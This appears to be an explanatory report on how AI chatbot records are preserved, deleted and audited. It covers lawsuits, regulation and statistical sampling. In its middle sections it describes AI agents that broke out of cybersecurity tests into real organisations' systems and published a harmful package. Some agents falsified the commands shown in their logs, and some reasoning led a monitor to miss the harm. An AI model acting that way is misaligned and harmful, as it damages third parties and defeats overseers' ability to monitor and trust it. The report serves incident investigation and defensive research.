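The news organisations also allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all of its API logs. A 30-day retention period would have roughly that effect if nobody suspended it, and OpenAI had told the Times about its deletion practices in February 2024. The harder question is whether the lawsuit had already obliged OpenAI to change those practices. The news organisations say the duty began in December 2023 at the latest, while OpenAI says the law requires only reasonable and proportionate steps.

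The news organisations' most specific allegation is that OpenAI deleted over a million of the sampled conversations while the preservation order was in force and replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The news organisations put the total at 10% of the sample, half from each cause. However, 731,402 is 3.7% of the 20 million conversations in the sample, so the total from their own figures is probably closer to 9%.

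The News Plaintiffs say Monaco's second round of testimony shows that OpenAI considered how to comply with the order and then took no steps to do so. Their account conflicts with OpenAI's June 2025 statement that it had taken the steps immediately available and was preserving text inputs and outputs from consumer ChatGPT and the API. Wang said in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

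The dates of the deletions could decide part of this dispute. OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it did not deliver the sample until December. If OpenAI deleted a conversation in August, the order would clearly apply. If a user deleted one in November, the news organisations might have to rely on the general duty to preserve evidence, or on the fact that OpenAI already knew the conversation was in the sample. Many of the relevant numbers and much of Monaco's testimony are redacted in the public version of their filing.

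They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat as established that ChatGPT's outputs include "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. OpenAI could not argue otherwise, and the court would tell the jury so. They also want OpenAI to pay their costs.

Under the federal rules, a court that finds prejudice from the loss of electronic evidence may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that prejudice. It may presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if it finds that the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. An engineer's failure to switch off one deletion process would therefore normally have milder consequences than a decision to let it run. With either sanction, the court would decide who bears the loss of the logs, but it still would not learn how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles.

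OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In its formal reply in August, the company accused the news organisations of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on producing evidence. OpenAI also described its conduct as routine practice in a heavily contested case (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

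OpenAI makes a similar accusation in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, saying that the Times secretly deleted evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. The side that asks for a preservation order also has a duty to preserve evidence.

Wang told the parties in July to propose a timetable for their arguments, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI's chronology of the case runs to 30 October 2026 and lists no ruling on the request. OpenAI chose the entries, but it included its defeat over the 20 million conversations.

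### The European Commission's order to X

Before opening a formal case, a regulator can order a company to preserve evidence. In January 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of real people, the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms.

The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 72 lets the Commission require a very large platform to keep the documents the Commission considers necessary for checking compliance. The Commission did not have to persuade a judge that X was about to delete something. It opened a formal investigation into Grok later the same month.

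Wang's order covered outputs, while the Commission described its own order as covering internal documents and data about Grok. Internal documents could show who approved the image feature, which safeguards staff had tested and when they learned of the abuse, but might not show what a particular user typed or how often Grok refused. The Commission's description does not make clear whether "data" includes stored prompts and images.

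This choice makes some sense for Grok. Many of the images appeared in public posts on X, where other people could copy them, but only X had its internal messages. However, X may also have the only copy of a prompt sent to Grok privately. If the order does not cover those prompts, X may delete them on its ordinary schedule before an investigator can read them.

The Commission's order also has a fixed end date, unlike Wang's, which ran until the court decided otherwise. A fixed date protects a company from an indefinite hold, but the regulator has to remember to extend it. If the Commission is still investigating in January 2027 and has not extended the date, this order will no longer prevent X from deleting the documents.

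### Chats that exist but that a family cannot see

In some disputes over a death, the company may still have the conversations but refuse to hand them over. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI. The estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions about his mother and that OpenAI had declined to provide the full history of his chats.

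The son had posted videos of some of the conversations online. These were useful evidence, but he had chosen what to show, so the estate could not tell from them whether ChatGPT had at other times challenged his beliefs or urged him to get help. The full history might support the estate's case or weaken it.

A legal hold would preserve that history, but it would not give the estate a right to read it. The chats were in the son's account, and his mother had never been a party to them, so her estate would need OpenAI's agreement or a court order to get them.

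Relatives can also destroy such evidence by accident. OpenAI told the New York court that when someone deletes an account, it removes the conversations from its systems within 30 days. A family member who deletes a dead relative's account while settling their affairs could start that process before anyone thinks to ask for the chats.

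## Reconstructing an incident from what was kept

Once a company has stopped deleting records, investigators have to work out what happened from those that remain. They find the relevant transcripts, put the events in order, identify the model and its settings, test possible explanations, and state what they cannot determine from the evidence. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026, after discovering that some of its models had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests.

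The records in this case were transcripts of Anthropic's own tests, which ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data. Anthropic also had the models' reasoning text and could still run the models. Few investigators of a deployed chatbot would have this much to work with.

### Finding the transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents, involving six runs.

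In each test, the model's task was to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, and the models entered the real systems of three organisations. The organisations had not noticed, and without the transcripts the intrusions might never have been discovered.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first review, which relied on AI agents to search for the relevant runs, missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total number of runs to seven.

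Anthropic still had the January transcript, but the first review missed the incident because nobody had opened the file. When a company reports how many records it searched, outsiders should also ask how it chose them and which ones it left out.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

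This is much better evidence than the first review, but it depends on the first scan, because Claude never reviewed the transcripts that the scan passed over. Finding all four known incidents again is a weak test of the method, because a scan with an independent 70% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four 24% of the time.

The reviewing model can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested a separate AI monitor on the incident that worried it most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package to a public repository. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and tool replies, the monitor flagged about 50%.

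In another incident, removing the reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions. It caught the incident when it also saw the reasoning, because the model had written about the harm it was causing. An investigator who uses AI to search transcripts would do well to search them twice, once with the reasoning and once without it.

### Putting the events in order

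The events in Anthropic's incidents were fairly easy to put in order. Each run involved one model working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours, so its transcript listed the actions in sequence. The events in the OpenAI incident were much harder to order because hundreds of agents acted at the same time.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR had around 1,300 transcripts, which included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. METR's investigators estimated them, then checked their method against exact times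 that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

The investigators also used the board to check how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the week of the attack. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part, often because the agent's working environment had been reset.

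In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had also made the log show a different command from the one they ran. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique but could not rule out subtler ones. An investigator who suspects tampering needs a second record that the agent could not reach, such as the log of the system that received the command.

On 6 July, after a security problem, OpenAI replaced the software repository that agents had been using to communicate, which erased an earlier message board. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing from the days that followed. OpenAI could have fixed the problem and kept the messages by copying the old repository first.

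METR's staff could not read all this material, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. METR also found that its agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made its report too charitable.

### Identifying the model and what it had in front of it

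Anthropic's seven runs involved four models: the early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Investigators need to know exactly which model acted because similar models can behave very differently in the same situation.

Anthropic replayed one turn of the Mythos 5 transcript, starting just before the model committed to publishing the package. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of these replays, while the newer Opus 5 held back in all of them. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5 and used only Opus 5 for the replays, what Mythos 5 did would have looked very unlikely.

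METR had no suitable model for replaying the OpenAI incident. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Neither METR nor, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers could run it. Disabling a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it also kept investigators from testing why the model acted as it did. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

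An investigator also has to know what text the model was given at each point. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the software periodically replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary, which is called *compaction*. The Mythos 5 run had two compactions in nearly 1,900 actions.

These summaries changed the model's answers. Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged that they might before the second compaction, but did so in about 40% of its answers just after it. An investigator who gave the model the full history instead of the summary would be testing it on an input it never received. For an accurate replay, the company needs to store each summary as well as the text it replaced.

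### Testing an explanation by replay

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. The company based this account largely on the models' own reasoning.

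By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation, attributing the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and partly to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. The revised explanation came mainly from further work on transcripts the company already had.

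In one experiment, researchers took each reply that Mythos 5 had received from its tools, showed it on its own to a fresh copy of the model, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the replies to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly concluded this in only three places, about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why it dismissed them.

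Replay tests an explanation more directly. A researcher cuts the stored transcript just before the action in question, changes one item and has the model continue many times. The researcher then does the same with the unchanged transcript and compares how often the model takes the action in each case. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the changed item probably affected the model's behaviour.

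Anthropic used this method to test whether Mythos 5 had acted because it thought the internet was simulated. When the model was about to commit to its plan, researchers added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Acknowledging that the target might be real therefore made little difference to whether the model went ahead.

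When researchers inserted a stronger line, stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of the replays, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The July explanation was therefore incomplete but not entirely wrong, since the model's behaviour changed when it was certain about the target, though not when it merely had doubts.

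The second result concerns the internal research model, which recognised the name of a real company in the original run and stopped its attack. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. Researchers then replayed the run from that moment, for up to ten actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, so the stored transcript, though accurate, recorded an unusual outcome.

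The company's name still had some effect. The model never backed off when researchers replaced the name with a fictional one, and it always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real.

The 5.5% figure covers only ten actions, so the model might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic says it does not know which is more likely.

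Researchers tested a different explanation for Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model had written in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often the model acted against the real site after each change to the transcript.

| Change to the transcript | Replays with any action against the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
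| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference. Most of the remaining 23% involved only reading pages or data. The two incidents could therefore need different remedies, even though both began with the same open connection.

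Anthropic acknowledges several limits to these replays. Edited evidence cannot reproduce the original environment perfectly. The earlier part of the transcript already contains harmful actions, so the model may partly be continuing what it appears to have been doing. Anthropic also used other AI models to classify the results, and its staff could not check every classification. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

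Another difficulty is that once a replay departs from the original run, the model may send a request that has no stored reply. In the longer replays, another Claude model made up the replies, so the results depend partly on how realistic those replies were.

Investigators can also stop a replay and question the model, but its answers are unreliable. When researchers described a question as a private note, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers, compared with 13% otherwise. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 at first said it was authorised to access the real site. When researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

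### What Anthropic could not establish

Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training. It found milder forms of biased reasoning in training transcripts, but these did not become more common as training went on. It also examined the models' internal calculations for signs of doubt that did not appear in their written reasoning. This produced only weak evidence, because the tools used can generate false explanations.

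Anthropic studied the January incident less closely than the others, partly because it found the incident so late. It asked the early version of Opus 4.6 some questions but did not replay the model's run with edited evidence. Even for the better-studied incidents, Anthropic had to correct two details the day after publication. The public repository had removed the harmful package in less than an hour, not after about 90 minutes, and the internal research model had gained access to one neighbouring system, not several.

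Outsiders can check only part of this account. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. No independent findings on the Anthropic incidents appear to be public yet. METR's *Updates* page listed no report on them in late November 2026, but the list is incomplete, since it also omitted METR's August report on OpenAI.

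When METR does report, readers may not see all of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a separate question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In it, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers.

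The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported another incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Those nine runs also show why it matters to keep the original transcripts. If the institute had lost them and repeated the test once under the same conditions, it would have had about a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, assuming problems occurred at the same rate.

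### Whether a deleted answer can be regenerated

Even if a company still has the model, asking it the same question again will reproduce a deleted answer only under narrow conditions, mainly because most AI systems choose their words partly at random.

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different choice can change the rest of the answer.

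Suppose the pharmacy has deleted the conversation in which its chatbot told a patient to take one tablet a day instead of two. The patient remembers her exact question, and the pharmacy still has the same model and system prompt. After the words "You should take", the model gives "two" a probability of 99.9% and "one" 0.1%, so each replay has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the wrong dose.

If p is the probability of the error in one replay and n is the number of independent replays, the chance of seeing the error at least once is:

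chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For 1,000 replays, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The pharmacy would need almost 3,000 replays for a 95% chance.

If the wrong dose appears in a replay, the pharmacy knows that its chatbot could have given that answer, but not whether it gave it to this patient. The chatbot may have given the wrong dose even if it never appears in 1,000 replays, because at the error rate in the example, that many replays would miss it 37% of the time.

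The replays still show that the complaint is plausible. If the chatbot has answered a million similar questions, about 1,000 patients may have received the wrong dose, which would be a good reason to warn them. The pharmacy would need other evidence, such as this patient's own copy of the conversation, to establish what she read.

Regenerating the exact wording is far less likely. Suppose the original answer had 200 tokens, and the model gave them a geometric mean probability of 80%. The chance of drawing the same 200 tokens again is 0.8^200, or about 4 in 100 billion billion. A replay might well produce the same advice in different words, but in some disputes the exact words matter.

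### Why fixed settings may not be enough

A company can remove the deliberate randomness by setting the *temperature*, which controls how varied the choices are, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

This happens partly because computers round numbers. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly.

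On a busy service, the order of the additions can depend on other people's requests. Providers process several requests together in a *batch*, and the chip may divide up the additions differently for a large batch than for a small one. The resulting difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same probability, it can change which one ranks higher, and the two answers diverge from that point.

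Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. They asked Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

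All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split: 992 said the physicist was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". Both are correct, but if the close choice had been between two doses of a medicine, the difference could have been serious.

The researchers then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, processing 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even with an improved version of the method.

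Later work has reduced this slowdown. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, added a repeatable mode later that month and reported that it was about 34% slower on average. That is manageable for an investigation, but a provider would have to use the mode for its ordinary traffic too. If the provider switched it on only afterwards, the replays would match each other but could all differ from the original answer.

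A company can therefore regenerate deleted answers if it set up the system for this in advance. It would have to keep the complete input, the model snapshot, the settings, any random seed, and the same software and type of hardware.

This would do little for privacy, because the company would have to keep the patient's question, which often reveals more about her than the answer does. If the system were repeatable, anyone who obtained the question and could run the model could also recover the answer.

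An agent's run is harder to regenerate because much of its input comes from outside the model. If an agent called a tool 500 times, the company needs the exact reply to each call, even if the model's calculations are repeatable. If one reply is missing, the replay may differ from the original run from that point on.

### Retired models and changed pages

A company may also stop offering a model before anyone investigates it. Customers then lose access, even if the company still has a copy. If a customer's software requests a model by a general name instead of an exact version, the company may switch the software to a newer version, and the customer may not notice.

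In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models the company uses significantly for its own work. This removes one of the main obstacles to investigating an old incident, but it does not give outsiders a right to run a retired model.

Anthropic's promise to preserve released models may not cover every version an investigator needs. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, saved partway through development. Anthropic still had that version in September, but the promise does not clearly require it to keep intermediate versions. A company could close this gap by keeping any version that has had access to real systems or external testing environments, at least for as long as it keeps the transcripts.

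Models with downloadable weights are easier to preserve, because anyone can keep a copy. A copy helps an investigator only if the operator used the published version unchanged. If a pharmacy had trained such a model further on its own documents, the investigator would need the pharmacy's version.

The weights are also only part of the system. If the pharmacy has since changed its system prompt or filters, running the old model in the current application can produce an answer that no patient received.

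Web pages and other outside services change too. The public repository removed Mythos 5's package, and the affected organisations have presumably secured their systems since. An agent that repeated the run on the live internet would get different replies from the start.

Rerunning the task might also do new damage, because Mythos 5 could attack somebody else if an investigator gave it the same open connection. Anthropic used stored and simulated replies for its replays, so its researchers could watch the model choose a harmful action without letting it carry the action out.

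## Auditing deployed behaviour when records are missing

Unlike someone investigating a single incident, an auditor can estimate how often a chatbot breaks a rule even when most of the conversations are missing, as long as the missing ones resemble those that remain.

### How much deletion an audit can survive

Suppose users have deleted 10% of a million chats. The company's rules were violated in 5% of the deleted chats and 0.5% of the rest, perhaps because people tend to delete chats they would not want anyone to see. That makes 5,000 deleted chats and 4,500 surviving chats with violations, so the true rate is 0.95%. An auditor who reads every surviving chat will report 0.5%, little more than half the true rate.

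If the company instead deletes 99% of the million chats at random, the auditor has 10,000 left, of which about 95 contain a violation. The estimate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, even though the company deleted almost ten times as many chats.

The size of the error in the audit is:

error = d × (x − k)

Here d is the share of chats deleted, x is the violation rate among the deleted chats and k is the rate among those kept. In the example the error is 0.1 × (5% − 0.5%), or 0.45 percentage points. Random deletion makes x and k roughly equal, so the error almost disappears however large d is. With selective deletion, reading more of the surviving chats does not reduce the error and makes the auditor more confident in the wrong number.

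Deleting a few chats can distort an audit as much as deleting many, if the deletions are selective enough. If users had deleted only 1% of the chats, but half of the deleted chats contained a violation, the audit would still report a violation rate of 0.5% when the true rate was almost 1%.

If a tenth of the chats have been deleted and 0.5% of the rest contain violations, an auditor can still calculate limits on the true violation rate without knowing anything about the deleted chats. The rate is 0.45% (0.9 × 0.5%) if none of the deleted chats contained a violation, and 10.45% if all of them did. The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of worst-case bound around 1990. The gap between the limits always equals the share of missing records, so when nothing survives, as with the AI drafts that Axon's Draft One did not save, the limits are 0% and 100%.

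A range from 0.45% to 10.45% is too wide for most purposes, but a little information about the deleted chats narrows it a lot. If the auditor can justify assuming that deleted chats were at most 20 times as likely as retained ones to contain a violation, the upper limit falls to 1.45%. Better still, the company could check a random sample of 1,000 of the chats it is about to delete. If 50 of them contained violations, the estimated rate would be about 5% among deleted chats, give or take 1.4 percentage points, and 0.95% overall, give or take 0.14 points.

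None of this works unless the auditor knows how many records are missing. A company can delete a chat's text and keep a marker with the date, the model version and the reason for deletion. Without such markers, an auditor may not notice a gap. Anthropic's first incident review overlooked a batch of transcripts, which had the same effect as a deletion until someone found them. The news organisations accuse OpenAI of replacing deleted chats in the New York sample with surviving ones. Replacing chats this way restores a sample's size but does not restore its original mix of chats.

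Published research on chatbots has such gaps too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations, but excluded deleted chats, users who had opted out of training, and banned accounts. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but an auditor would expect to find much of the misuse in the excluded data.

### A small sample kept for years

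The cheapest protection against routine deletion is to select a small random sample of conversations as they take place and keep it much longer than the rest. If a company keeps all conversations for 30 days, keeping a random 1% for two years adds about seven days' worth of conversations to what it stores, or 24%.

At 100,000 conversations a day, the sample grows by about 30,000 a month. An auditor who arrives 18 months after a model update can compare samples from the months before and after the update. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand would appear about 30 times in each month's sample.

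A small sample like the travel agency's 1% will usually lack the conversation an investigator needs. Even if ten people complain about separate conversations, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is under 10%. The sample can also miss a fault an auditor is looking for, if the fault is very rare. A fault that affects one conversation in a million would occur about 36 times a year at this company, and the year's sample would have only a 31% chance of including at least one case.

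The company can improve those odds by keeping a larger share of the risky conversations, provided it records each conversation's chance of being kept. Suppose 50,000 of a million conversations concern doses of medicine. The company keeps 10% of those and 1% of the others, and an auditor finds errors in 50 of the 5,000 dose conversations and 19 of the 9,500 others. Each dose error represents ten in the full set and each other error represents 100, which gives an estimate of 2,400 errors, or 0.24%. Dividing the 69 errors by the 14,500 conversations kept would give 0.48%, about twice the correct estimate.

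If users can delete their chats from the sample, it becomes selective again. Data-protection law may require a company to honour deletion requests, but the company can keep a marker for each deleted chat so that the auditor can calculate how much the missing chats could affect the results.

### Sampling whole conversations and users

A company that saves a random 1% of single messages will miss faults that depend on more than one message. A patient might mention a penicillin allergy early in a conversation, and the chatbot might recommend amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, 30 messages later. The recommendation looks harmless by itself. The chance of saving both messages is one in 10,000. If the company instead saved a random 1% of whole conversations, the chance would be one in 100.

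Sampling single messages also gives long conversations more weight. A 200-message conversation is 100 times as likely as a two-message one to be the source of a sampled message, so a fault that occurs mainly in long conversations would look more common than it would if measured per conversation.

Some patterns, such as the repeated attacks described earlier, are visible only across several conversations. If the chatbot has a memory, its answer may also depend on an allergy the patient mentioned last week. To find these links, the company has to choose users at random and keep everything they write during a set period.

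Keeping many conversations per user provides less statistical information than keeping the same number from separate people, because conversations by the same person tend to be alike. For equal-sized groups, the usual correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number per user and r is how strongly one user's conversations resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If 500 users have 20 conversations each and r is 0.1, the 10,000 conversations are about as informative as 3,400 from separate people. The loss of privacy may matter more, because a person's entire history reveals far more than one chat. A company might therefore keep a larger sample of individual conversations and a much smaller sample of users' full histories.

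### Checking outputs before they are deleted

A company can also measure its system's behaviour while the records exist and then keep only the results. This kind of monitoring is already common. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

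The warning applies to every live check. A classifier misses some violations and raises some false alarms, and an auditor can correct for both:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the classifier flags 0.8% of conversations, catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent conversations, then about 0.5% of all conversations are violations. But if the false-alarm rate was 0.7%, the share of violations falls to 0.17%. An auditor who doubts the original false-alarm rate needs some of the old conversations to check it, and the company may have deleted them all.

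People can also disagree about the label. OpenAI had clinicians grade responses to such conversations, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A stored count preserves only the original judgements, so a later auditor with a stricter definition of a bad answer can't apply it.

Live checks work well for known faults and, unlike a stored archive, can include chats that users later delete. They are of little use for a fault that nobody has thought to define.

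### Summaries written by a model

A more open-ended method is to have a model summarise large numbers of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described such a system in *Clio* (2024). A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model names each group and arranges the groups into broader categories. The system then drops groups with too few users and automatically checks for any remaining private information before showing analysts the groups instead of the conversations.

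In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in many languages with known topics, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. On real traffic, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation looked like a violation, but the similarity between them revealed the network. Checking conversations one at a time would probably have missed it.

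*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Someone reading random transcripts by hand would need to get through thousands to find a few cases.

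These summaries miss rare events, because the rule that protects a small group of users from being identified also hides a fault that affected only three people. They also cover only the questions someone chose to ask at the time. If Clio had summarised what users wanted but not whether the answers were correct, nobody could later work out an error rate from the summaries. And because a model wrote them, it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. An auditor who suspects this has to compare a sample of the summaries with the original conversations while those still exist.

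### Testing the system from outside

People without access to a company's logs can question its chatbot and keep the answers themselves. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC coordinated a large test of this kind, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

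The broadcasters now have a dated record that no company can delete, and they can repeat the same questions later to see whether the assistants improve. But 45% is the share of faulty answers to the questions they chose. The share among the answers people received about the news that month may have been different, because the public may ask easier or harder questions.

Testers can also measure how much answers vary by repeating each question. McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots 100 times each, producing 9,000 answers (*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, 2025). No chatbot directly answered any question that clinicians had rated as very high risk. That is reassuring about single questions, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become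 less reliable in long conversations, which testing one question at a time would not reveal.

Outsiders' tests also lack the memories, files and custom instructions that shape the answers a real user gets. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that pre-release tests can't account for how users and deployers later modify a system or connect it to other services. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that OpenAI calls eval-awareness.

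Above all, an outside test, like a rerun of a deleted conversation on today's model, cannot show how an earlier version behaved.

### Conversations that users donate

Users sometimes still have copies of conversations that the company has deleted, and can give them to researchers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

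Donated logs like these show how a harm developed over months, which test questions and aggregate totals cannot do. The study could not show how common such harm is, since the researchers selected people because something had gone wrong for them. Many of the 19 participants came from a support group, and others had already appeared in the press.

Donors can also leave out conversations that embarrass them, and people who died or never noticed the harm cannot donate. Researchers could reduce these problems by recruiting a larger, independent panel of users at random and collecting their chats from then on. However, people who agree to share their chats may still use a chatbot differently from people who refuse.

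### Does short retention do much harm to audits?

Deleting old transcripts arguably does not prevent a useful audit of deployed behaviour. A large chatbot service produces enough conversations in a day for a random sample of them to measure any common fault. Regulators and users mostly care about the system people use now, and a company cannot repair a version it has retired. Deleting text by age is also far less selective than letting users choose what to delete. A company that measures a fault every week and keeps the 52 results can describe the whole year without keeping any transcripts, and those results would not expose private conversations if they were stolen.

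An unexpected fault can still come to light before the logs are deleted if it is obvious to millions of people. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The checks OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update did not include a test for flattery, but users noticed within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update while a 30-day log would still have covered the entire episode.

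The argument is much weaker for faults that are hard to notice. Chan and colleagues warn that detecting delayed and diffuse harms may require long-term tracking across many kinds of use.

Sharma and colleagues had a broad sample of conversations from a single week in December 2025. To find out whether the problem had grown since late 2024, they used conversations in which users had pressed a feedback button, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The rate rose over the year, but people who give feedback are not a random selection of users, and the kind of person who gives it may have changed. Keeping a random 1% of ordinary conversations from 2024 would have avoided most of that doubt.

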